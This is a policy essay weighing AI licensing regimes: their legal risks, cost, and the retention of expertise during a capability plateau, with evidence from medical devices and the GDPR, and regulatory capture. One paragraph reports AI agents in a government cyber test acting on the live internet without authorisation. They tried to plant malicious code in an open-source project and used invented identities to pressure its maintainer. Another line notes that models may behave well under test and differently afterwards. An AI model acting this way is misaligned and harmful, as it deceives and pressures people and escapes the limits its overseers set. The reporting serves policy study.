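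A company may then sue and could argue that the licence violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because software is a form of expression. The best-known case concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and needed a government licence to publish it abroad. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that his code was speech. The appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and the case ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that nobody reads as prose.

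Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow licensing with proper safeguards even if they treated a model as speech. The Supreme Court took that approach to film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring that the censor decide quickly and that the filmmaker have quick access to a court. A small agency could struggle to comply with a similar rule for AI. If its five competent testers needed four months to examine a model and the law gave them one, the agency might have to approve the model without fully examining it or lose in court.

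Mark and Scher think claims that a licence denies companies a fair procedure pose little danger, as long as the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and from when. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A company's lawyers would surely be less confident than Mark and Scher that model weights aren't speech, a question no court has settled. AI companies are also willing to take the government to court. By June 2026 Anthropic was suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply-chain risk", according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026).

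A lawsuit lengthens the lead time only if a court suspends the rule while it considers the case, or strikes the rule down and makes the agency start over. Bernstein waited about three years between the district court's ruling and the appeals court's. But Congress can make litigation much faster. The 2024 law forcing the sale of TikTok sent challenges straight to one appeals court, and the Supreme Court rejected a free-speech challenge to the law less than nine months after President Biden signed it. The delay from litigation could therefore range from nothing to several years, and much of the difference depends on how Congress drafts the law.

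This is a stronger reason to legislate early than the difficulty of hiring, because a government can recruit testers quickly if it pays enough, but it can't pay for a faster final court judgment. However, US courts generally hear challenges only from people whom a law harms or is about to harm, so a power that is enacted but not used may remain untested in court until it is needed in an emergency.

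### Does expertise keep?

The record since 2023 suggests that if a government builds a good testing team and AI progress then slows, the government will find it hard to keep the team until progress resumes.

One difficulty is that people leave. Some staff at Britain's AI Security Institute call their work a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to go back to industry. The institute had an interim director in May 2026. By November it had two new directors, whose names appear on the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had become vice-chair. It kept testing models throughout, so turnover alone needn't ruin a team that keeps recruiting. A plateau in AI progress might make recruitment harder because the work would be less exciting, or easier because AI companies would stop paying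 staff millions. It's unclear which effect would be larger.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The British institute built two simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. In May 2026 a newer version of Mythos completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A range that models can complete can still show that they have become dangerous, but it is much less useful for telling which of two later models is more dangerous.

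The AI Security Institute found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, performance would grow almost threefold in a year and about 22-fold in three years. If a government built its tests and didn't update them for three years, they would no longer measure the right things.

If AI progress plateaued, though, the same tests would stay useful for much longer because the models would hardly change. That would make it less expensive to keep a regulator in reserve, but only until progress resumed. Officials would then have outdated tests and perhaps nobody who remembered how to build new ones.

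Testers also need practice at testing safely. On 28 July 2026 the British institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute admitted that its own design choices had partly enabled this, and it planned to monitor future tests as they ran, which it thought would have caught the problem sooner. The incident was embarrassing for a safety institute, but the team learned something about the agents of 2026 that it would not have found in a manual from 2024.

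The British institute has never had a licence application to decide. Its staff have kept their skills by testing models, doing research and helping the security services. That suggests a government can keep experts in practice without an approval regime. But models were improving fast throughout, so there was always something new to test, and nobody has yet kept such a team in practice through a plateau.

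Politics may be the greatest threat to expertise built up in advance. Britain gave its institute more money despite renaming it in 2025 and changing governments. In the United States, a new administration was able to rename, restrict and partly relocate the center within two years because its predecessor had created it without an act of Congress. A statute could protect the budget, the director's term and the right to publish. It wouldn't make a hostile president appoint good people, but it would make dismantling the center slower and more visible.

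### Reservists and contractors

A government can keep expertise available more cheaply by leaving experts in their ordinary jobs and calling on them when necessary. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a civilian reserve, modeled on the military reserves, of technologists who would work for the government at least 38 days a year. The EU has a similar scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who advise the AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model.

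Such a reserve would suit a plateau. Its members would stay current at someone else's expense, and the government would pay them for 38 days instead of a whole year. In an emergency, the government could have dozens of capable people within weeks, provided they already had clearances and had practised on its systems.

But many of the best candidates work for the companies they would be examining. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900bn, so he gave up a large potential gain. Few reservists would do the same for 38 days' work a year. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, objected when the chair of a British public research agency took a senior lobbying job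 at Anthropic and planned to keep both posts. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether some conflicts are too serious to be resolved by stepping aside from particular decisions. In a reserve of AI testers, some probably would be, since an OpenAI engineer shouldn't help decide whether Anthropic may release a model, or the reverse. That leaves a much smaller pool of academics, nonprofit staff and people who have recently left the industry.

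Governments can avoid some of this delay by contracting outside evaluators. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9m of technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models, and nonprofits such as METR already test models. A government that signs a contract in advance can have an experienced team almost immediately. But contractors need the same access as officials, and developers can limit it. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, and a government's contract with an evaluator can't override such redactions unless a law does.

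Reservists and contractors would therefore mainly speed up the testing, which Britain managed in six months. With them on call, a government might cut that to weeks. They would save little of the 30 months the EU needed to obtain its powers, and none of the time an American agency might spend in court.

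## What does an approval requirement cost while capabilities stand still?

In the invented example, live approval cost $1bn a year, including the burden on companies. That burden would be much heavier for smaller companies. A company that spends $1bn training a model would barely notice a compliance bill of a few million dollars, but the same bill might stop a smaller company from training one. In a plateau, more of the applicants would probably be smaller companies, because chips would keep getting cheaper while the leaders made no progress.

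### Where the cost comes from

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as the combined power to make a firm test its product and to decide from the results whether the firm may go ahead. They point out that most of the cost comes from the tests, not from the agency's decision. Even an idle regime that approves every application therefore makes every applicant pay for the tests.

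Much of the cost of seeking approval is fixed. A $20m model may need nearly as many lawyers, evaluators and security checks as a $1bn model, and a larger company can spread the expense over more customers. It also learns from each application what officials want.

Waiting costs money too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up spends $3m a month on staff and offices and waits seven months for a decision. The wait costs it $21m, while an established rival can keep selling its previous model. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a further problem for makers of medical devices. A patent runs from the day of filing, so every month of review shortens the time in which the maker can sell the device without competition.

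AI companies depend less on patents, but their models go out of date. At the rate the time horizons METR measures have been growing, a model delayed by seven months would be released with about a third of the horizon of its newest rivals. If capabilities stopped improving, it would still be competitive, so delay would do less damage than it does now, which critics of an idle regime should take into account.

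Companies may also not know what the regulator will accept. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied this problem by comparing the first medical device of each kind with those that followed. The first devices spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval, which Stern estimated would add at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, and approval became faster when the regulator published objective guidelines. Small firms were also less likely to introduce the first device of a kind, perhaps because they could not afford the wait.

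The first companies to apply to an AI licensing agency would probably be large ones, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that could afford to go first. If capabilities then plateaued, later applicants would bring models much like those the agency had already approved. They would face less uncertainty than the first applicants did, provided officials had written down what they learned. A plateau should therefore reduce the costs of delay and uncertainty, so the critics' case depends mainly on the fixed costs.

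### A fixed threshold and cheaper chips

Those fixed costs could grow in importance, as in this invented example. A law requires approval for any training run above a certain number of operations. Such a run costs $100m when the law passes, and the application costs the developer $5m. The best models then stop improving, but the price of computation falls by 30% a year.

| Years after the law passes | Cost of a run at the threshold | The $5m bill as a share of that cost |
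|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | 5% |
| 1 | $70m | 7% |
| 3 | $34m | 15% |
| 5 | $17m | 30% |

The law and the cost of approval stay the same throughout, and a model at the threshold isn't necessarily more dangerous in the fifth year than in the first. But many more companies can afford a $17m training run than a $100m one, and approval now adds almost a third to the cost of the $17m run.

The 30% rate is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more computing performance each year from 2023 to 2025, which made the same computation about 33% cheaper each year. At that rate, the run would cost less than $14m after five years, and the application would add 37% to that cost. Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 36% to 66% more performance a year, so the application could add between 23% and 63%.

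The true share could be lower for two reasons. Epoch AI measured only the purchase price of chips, but developers also pay for staff and electricity, which may not get cheaper. The improvement was also uneven. There was almost none until mid-2024, then it roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. If a plateau discouraged chipmakers from developing the next generation, prices might fall more slowly.

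Forecasters expect many more models to cross today's thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models trained with more than 10^25 operations in April 2025, and two with more than 10^26. They expected 103 to 306 models above the lower figure by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the higher one. The lower figure is the threshold in the EU's AI Act and in ControlAI's proposal for training licences. No single regulator would have to deal with all these models, since some developers will release theirs only in other countries. But the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, and a law might cover them too.

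Kumar and Manning assumed that the total computation used for AI would grow about fourfold each year, so their forecast describes a boom. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a scenario closer to a plateau, in which AI progress disappoints investors and spending levels off after companies finish the data centres they are already building. Only about three new models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Even so, 61 notable models exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, compared with 235 if recent trends continue. Capabilities might still rise through better methods while investment is flat, but the scenario shows how the number of applicants could grow after the leaders stop building larger models.

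Legislators could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But the threshold would rise only while the largest run kept growing. If that growth stopped, trailing developers would reach the threshold as chips became cheaper, and someone would have to raise it deliberately, on evidence that models at that level were safe.

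A fixed threshold would also miss some models as capable as those it covers. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms make computation between 1.8 and 5.3 times as effective each year. Even at the lowest rate, after five years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with about a nineteenth of the computation. It wouldn't need a licence, but a less efficient competitor that used enough computation to reach the threshold would.

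### When the rules for medical devices got lighter

Medical devices provide some of the best evidence on who gains when approval becomes easier. The FDA puts them in three classes. A Class III device generally needs full approval with clinical evidence, a Class II device usually needs only to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and a Class I device generally needs just a registered factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, dealing with the FDA cost an average of $75m for the Class III route and $24m for the Class II route.

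*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a lower class. It compared the change in each type with the change over the same years in similar types that had not moved. For the 12 types that went from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative, patent filings and new submissions rose by 140% to 315%. The number of new firms entering rose by 600%, from about one per device type every ten years to about seven.

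Firms with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced firms. This is good evidence that strict approval requirements protect established companies from competition, even if nobody intends them to.

The effect on safety is less clear. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries and deaths after moves from Class III to Class II, but the preferred comparison suggested a substantial rise in hospitalisations. The study's twelve device types are too few to rule out real harm. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution described the safety results in an earlier draft as mixed in direction and somewhat noisy.

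Results were better when devices moved from Class II to Class I, and hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers attributes this to manufacturers losing the defence in court that FDA clearance had given them. They then had more to fear from lawsuits, and the larger firms, which had the most money to lose, improved their products most. If an AI licence gave developers a similar defence, it could weaken their reasons to be careful. A licensing law could avoid this by stating that approval is not a defence in court.

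These results don't show that AI models could safely go without approval. The FDA chose device types that already looked relatively safe, and Rogers estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II makes it less safe until the type has been on the market for about 30 years. A five-year plateau would give AI a much shorter record. Daily use by millions of people would quickly reveal a model's common faults, but might never reveal a rare catastrophic one.

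We also shouldn't expect a sevenfold increase in new AI companies. A device firm can often start with one doctor's invention, while a company near the frontier needs scarce researchers and a lot of computing power, whether or not it needs a licence. But the advantage for experienced firms would probably carry over to AI, because it comes from knowing how to satisfy a regulator.

### Apps and the European privacy law

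Even without an approval requirement, rules can keep products off the market. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data and requires companies to protect it, but app developers do not need approval to launch. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app releases then fell by 47.2%.

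The missing apps included good ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, users lost about a third of the benefit they had been getting from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

They also surveyed 650 German app developers. Administrative burdens were a problem for 85% of them, and 36% said they did not know the details of the rules. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

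An important weakness of the study is that it had no good group of unaffected apps for comparison, because the GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is. Other changes in the Play Store at that time could therefore account for part of the fall. The law also cut some developers' income by restricting targeted advertising, which an AI licence wouldn't do.

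Most apps are cheap to build, and a developer with a few hundred users may give up rather than read a long regulation. A company that can afford a $17m training run can also afford a lawyer, so licensing would deter a smaller share of model developers than the GDPR did of app developers. The GDPR is a closer comparison for the licence that ControlAI wants for applications. Even if the regulator automatically approved familiar kinds of application, developers would have to find out whether theirs qualified, and those with unusual applications would have to wait for approval.

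### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

A high cost might be acceptable if approval worked as well for AI as it does for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for that exist yet.

Patients take the same molecule that the drug company tested. But developers and their customers can keep changing an AI model by training it further or connecting it to other software, and either may make it more dangerous. The regulator therefore has to decide which changes require a new application. Requiring one for every change would incur the $5m cost each time, while requiring none would let a company win approval for a safe model and then turn it into a dangerous one.

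Drug testers also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can use large trials to measure how often they occur. AI testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave well during a test but differently afterwards.

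The regulator then has to make companies comply, which is hard even with drugs. Five years after the FDA approved 2008's new drugs, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. US agencies supervise banks much more closely, but they employ over 60,000 bank examiners to do it, about 600 times the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, also expects mandatory safety tests before release to be ineffective, because the risks are so broad, people can use a model in so many ways, and the technology changes so fast. A plateau would remove the last difficulty. Testers would see similar models year after year, so they could compare results and learn which tests predicted trouble.

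But a plateau would make developers harder to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell think approval is more feasible in an industry with a few large firms. Frontier AI is somewhat like this because training is so expensive, and data centre owners can notice a very large training run even if the developer doesn't disclose it. As computation gets cheaper, more companies can train a frontier model and each run is easier to hide. The falling prices that make a licence burdensome for small companies would also make it easier for them to avoid getting one.

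Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. The FDA took decades to develop its system. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug was effective until 1962. AI regulation could develop in the same way, with officials learning what to test under lighter rules first. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a serious problem with this approach, because society might not recover from the accident that officials learn from.

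Required testing also produces knowledge that a company might not pay for on its own. A company that needs permission has a reason to test more than it otherwise would, and the regulator can specify how it does the tests. Over time the FDA learned to approve many drugs based on early measurements, such as whether a tumour shrinks, without waiting to see how long patients live. An AI regulator might likewise discover that a cheap test predicts a dangerous capability.

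During a plateau, officials would probably learn a lot from the first few applications and much less from the sixtieth application for a similar model, though its developer would still pay the full cost of applying. Officials could also gain some of this knowledge without licensing, because a government can require tests without having the power to refuse permission.

### Is the burden large enough to matter?

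Supporters of licensing can reply that compliance costs are tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives two of the higher estimates of compliance costs under the EU's AI Act: up to €400,000 for some types of AI system, and up to 17% of a system's total cost. The second comes from a 2021 study, which predates most of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so neither figure is a good guide to the cost of a frontier licence. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that costs on this scale already give companies a reason to look for ways around the law.

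Frontier budgets are far larger. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold each year since 2020 and will pass $1bn by 2027. A bill of €400,000 would be less than 0.1% of that. The hypothetical $5m would be 0.5%, and the $75m that a Class III medical device costs its maker would be 7.5%. Fees and paperwork of this size would hardly discourage a leading developer, although a long delay might.

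The reply is much weaker for the followers. Five years into the hypothetical plateau, $5m would be 30% of the cost of a run at the threshold, and $75m would be more than four times that cost. So the size of frontier budgets is a good argument for licensing the leaders, but not for a rule that also covers everyone who catches up with them.

The usual answer is to exempt small companies or models that are cheap to train. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends matching obligations to risk and notes that thresholds often spare some companies from burdensome rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, used a threshold of $100m in training costs. A dollar threshold has an advantage during a plateau because a training run of a given size falls below it as computation gets cheaper. In the invented example, a run that initially cost as much as the threshold would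 cost a follower $70m a year later, so the follower would no longer need approval.

However, a model's danger depends on what it can do, not what it cost. If models at the plateau are harmless, exempting the followers does no harm, but then the leaders don't need licences either. If the models are dangerous, the exempted companies are probably the ones with the fewest safety staff.

It would be better for the government to pay for small companies' tests. Judging by the US center's budget, its evaluations have cost less than $500,000 each. A full safety case would cost more, but if the government did the testing, small companies could meet the same standard as large ones without paying as much. Taxpayers would then pay for any unnecessary tests, but that cost would at least be easier to see.

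Approval might also help the industry by making customers more confident. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compares medical devices in the United States and in Europe, where makers could sell with less testing. It finds that the stricter American tests produced valuable information about quality, and that US testing was close to the level with the greatest overall benefit, so for some products the tests are worth the delay and the lost competition.

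An official test of an implant is very valuable because patients can't try one out before surgery. AI customers can try a model on their own work, and many have bought models that no regulator had approved. But they can't easily find out whether a model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and most of the people at risk from that aren't customers. The main benefit of AI approval would therefore be public safety rather than buyers' confidence. If capabilities levelled off while models were harmless, approval would add very little safety to justify its cost.

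## Do regulators with little to decide get captured or lose public trust?

Strict approval of medical devices sheltered experienced firms from competition, whether or not anyone intended it to. Critics of an idle AI regulator fear a worse problem, capture, in which the largest companies steer its decisions towards their own interests. A regulator with little to decide would be easier to capture in some ways, but companies would also have less to gain from capturing it. The evidence from AI is indirect because the United States, Britain and the EU have never licensed frontier models.

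### What counts as capture

The classic theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political influence would rather have limits on entry than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for federal certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while freight grew.

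Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker. States allowed heavier trucks where railways carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks, which seemed to show the railways' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that those states may have had fewer people, which would have made heavy trucks less dangerous. They add that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas within about a decade of the article, which is hard to explain if industries control their regulators.

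In a 1955 book, the political scientist Marver Bernstein blamed regulatory capture on the age of agencies. *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978) summarises his theory: agencies grow rigid as they get older, lose general political support and end up captured. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, had predicted much the same in 1892, when he advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would side more with the railroads as it aged. His letter, which scholars often quote as proof of capture, proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*.

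Barry Weingast's *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (1978) explains capture by voters' attention rather than the agency's age. In Weingast's model, an agency serves a broad group of voters as long as they choose between candidates partly on the issue it regulates. Once they stop, producers dominate the agency, but it can recover if voters start to care again. The model fits an idle AI regulator better than Bernstein's theory does, because a plateau could make the public lose interest in a regulator that was only a few years old.

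Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture too easily. To prove capture, they require an account of the public interest that could in principle be refuted, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that they admit probably no case meets this standard without controversy. The test will therefore miss some real capture, but it separates capture from rules that benefit the industry only as a side effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that even useful safety rules can favour large firms. The American banking reforms of 2010, for example, led many small banks to close or sell up, an effect that ethics rules for officials wouldn't prevent.

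Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and believe it is now much more common than capture that keeps rivals out.

### Would idleness make it worse?

If capabilities leveled off while models were still harmless, newspapers would lose interest, safety groups would lose donors, and legislators would stop asking questions. Before long, almost everyone reading the regulator's draft rules would work for a company that has to follow them. Officials would also depend on those companies for information and perhaps for their next jobs. In Weingast's model, producers gain control of the regulator under these conditions.

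Some evidence suggests that public attention matters this much. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to Moss and Carpenter's book, describes research finding that American mine-safety regulators became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. It also recounts how Congress passed a toxic-waste cleanup law in 1980, over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after the press exposed the contamination at Love Canal. If AI capabilities levelled off below the danger level, there would be no such disasters to renew public attention.

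Companies have little reason to lobby for more lenient decisions from a regulator that approves everything, but they may still want it to keep rivals out. When progress plateaus, the leaders can no longer stay ahead by having better models, and cheaper chips let others catch up. An expensive licence then becomes more valuable to the companies that already have one. An idle regime is therefore probably at greater risk of Stigler's kind of capture than of the corrosive kind.

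A plateau would also remove some of the conditions that make capture easy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, companies' superior information and the concentration of resources in a few firms among them. If progress slowed, officials could catch up with what the companies know, and more companies could complain when the regulator favoured one of them. Bernstein himself wrote in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that it can become hard to tell regulating an industry from promoting it when its technology is untested and changing fast.

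How much capture matters depends on how much good the regime does. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong if it isn't. In the invented example used earlier, with a 5% yearly chance of a dangerous surprise, live approval saved an expected $3bn a year compared with having nothing, and cost $1.2bn. Capture would have to waste another $1.8bn a year to become strong. At a 3% chance, $0.6bn would be enough. At 1%, the regime costs more than it saves even without capture. So an amount of capture that the public could tolerate in a busy regulator might make an idle one harmful.

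### Kapoor and Narayanan's case against licensing

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, that licensing would strengthen a few companies without stopping misuse. Someone who wants to misuse AI can ignore the law and train a model without a licence. Governments could monitor data centres for large training runs, but the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, so they would have to monitor more and more data centres. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same quality became 44 times cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, had cost less than $1m to train. They thought licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but would delay the problem by a few years at most.

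Only a handful of companies could build the best models, so a security flaw in one model would affect thousands of products. If employers all screened applicants with the same model, someone rejected by one might be rejected by all. Those companies would also decide what chatbots may say, and could dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have a wide range of academics, companies and nonprofits build and test advanced models.

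Both halves of their argument are strongest during a plateau, when falling prices make training runs easier to hide and make a licence a bigger barrier to newcomers. They are weaker for the leading models of 2026. A few years' delay might also be valuable if people used it to prepare defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote that the lobbying for licences could itself be seen as regulatory capture. The lobbying would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because no policy had changed.

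### What the companies lobbied for

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Microsoft president Brad Smith and Google chief executive Sundar Pichai all called for AI regulation in 2023. Smith compared an AI licence to a driving licence, while Pichai spoke in more general terms. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, the economist Bruce Yandle explains such appeals with his theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers liked the bans because they removed legal competition for a day. Yandle accepts that Altman may have been sincere but thinks he may also have been a bootlegger, since OpenAI could help set the standards its rivals would have to meet.

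The companies did not keep asking for licences, which suggests that they didn't mainly want protection from competition. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill didn't require a licence, and argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic was more favourable and, after the legislature amended the bill, told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

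Companies have been more accepting of lighter rules. According to Winter and Bullock, no AI company covered by the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule objected to its basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would have to report and how often. The rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Some leading companies have also asked for mandatory audits, which would cost them more than reporting. Dean Ball, a critic of centralised AI regulation, accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

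The best study of how AI companies exert influence is Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, plus one current and one former congressional staffer. They did not contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees looked at a table of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. Two members of the team then coded the transcripts independently.

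| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for instance by framing AI as a race with China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none at all. They described companies trying to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act and widen its exemption for open-source models. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence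 companies had.

The sample was small and not random, so the counts show what these experts had noticed, not how much each channel changes policy. There was also no frontier regulator to study. One interviewee predicted that officials would move into industry on the scale seen in defence because a company's survival could depend on how an agency interpreted one line of law, but this prediction concerns a regulator with a lot to decide.

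More recent evidence also points towards efforts to weaken regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of what it classifies as capture mechanisms, and one of the most common justifications was that regulation stifles innovation. An attempt to influence policy does not prove that a regulator has been captured.

All this lobbying took place while the leaders could outpace their competitors. If a plateau ended that advantage, some might become interested in licensing again.

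### Trust without capture

A regulator can also lose the public's trust even if no company has influenced it. If it approves every model for five years, people will ask what it is for. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it had no dangerous models to catch or failed to catch them. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous and the regulator's tests miss all of them. There is still about a 30% chance that none of the first 60 models it approves is dangerous, so a clean record is weak evidence that its tests work.

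Officials with little to decide might look for new things to refuse. Because "frontier" is a relative term, they would always have models to examine. Ball lists groups whose incomes AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, media companies and the healthcare industry, and expects them to try to influence a central regulator. An agency founded to prevent biological attacks could end up deciding whether a chatbot may draft a will. Even many of the agency's supporters would see that as mission creep, and they would be less likely to believe its next warning. If a new danger does appear, the agency can avoid that impression by asking the legislature to extend its remit.

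Superficial approvals may do more harm than capture or loss of public trust. If officials approve a model after a superficial test, customers may relax their own checks and legislators may assume that someone is dealing with the problem. Olney thought a nominal regulator would protect the railroads in this way, by satisfying the public and preventing stricter laws. The regulator could reduce the danger by stating what it tested and what it didn't, instead of certifying the model as generally safe.

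It is unclear how much trust an idle regulator would lose. In a 2011 poll cited by Carpenter and Moss, 73% of Americans wanted stricter regulation of food safety and 70% wanted it for medicines, when fewer than 20% trusted the federal government. So people can distrust the government and still want it to protect them. But most people have had food poisoning or know someone harmed by a drug, whereas an AI regulator during a plateau in AI progress would be guarding against harms that had never happened.

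### Winter and Bullock's replies

Winter and Bullock consider three objections to building up the government's capacity. One is that officials who have regulatory tools will look for reasons to use them. They admit they can't rule this out, but they think it short-sighted to keep regulators weak on purpose, and they want Congress and the White House to supervise them. They also point out that testing models, hiring experts and protecting whistleblowers are not easily abused.

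That is a good defence of their plan, but it doesn't apply to licensing, because a regulator that can refuse licences may look for reasons to do so. They also seem too optimistic about supervision if AI progress plateaus, since elected politicians would then have the least reason to pay attention. And supervision from the White House can damage a regulator, as CAISI's loss of independence in 2026 shows.

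Another objection is that flexible rules, which let an agency act quickly, take decisions away from elected legislators and sometimes from public consultation. Winter and Bullock accept this drawback and would limit what Congress delegates. They answer that an unprepared government might do something much less democratic, such as suddenly taking over AI development. This is plausible, but they also want the agency to define "frontier model", and an agency with little to do could use that power to give itself more work. Congress could let the agency narrow the definition on its own but require a vote to widen it, though this would slow the response to a danger that the old definition missed.

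The objection they take most seriously is that a government might use its capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. They therefore don't propose wider emergency powers, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. They suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. That might prevent some abuses, but it wouldn't stop an official from delaying a licence because a company had criticised the president. Their stronger argument is that a government can get much better at testing models without gaining much power over its citizens, which is also a reason to be more wary of licensing than of testing.

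### Safeguards and the evidence for them

An expiry date, or sunset clause, would end the regime unless the legislature renewed it. This directly addresses idleness, because supporters would have to justify keeping the regime every few years. The evidence that sunset clauses prevent capture is thin, and Moss and Carpenter don't include them among the safeguards they review. Congress can end a regulator without one, as it did with the Civil Aeronautics Board, but it took 40 years to pass the law deregulating airlines. In a quiet period, the companies that benefit from a licence might also be the main lobbyists over renewal. The regime could also expire shortly before an unexpected development, so the law should at least keep the testing staff in place when the licensing power lapses.

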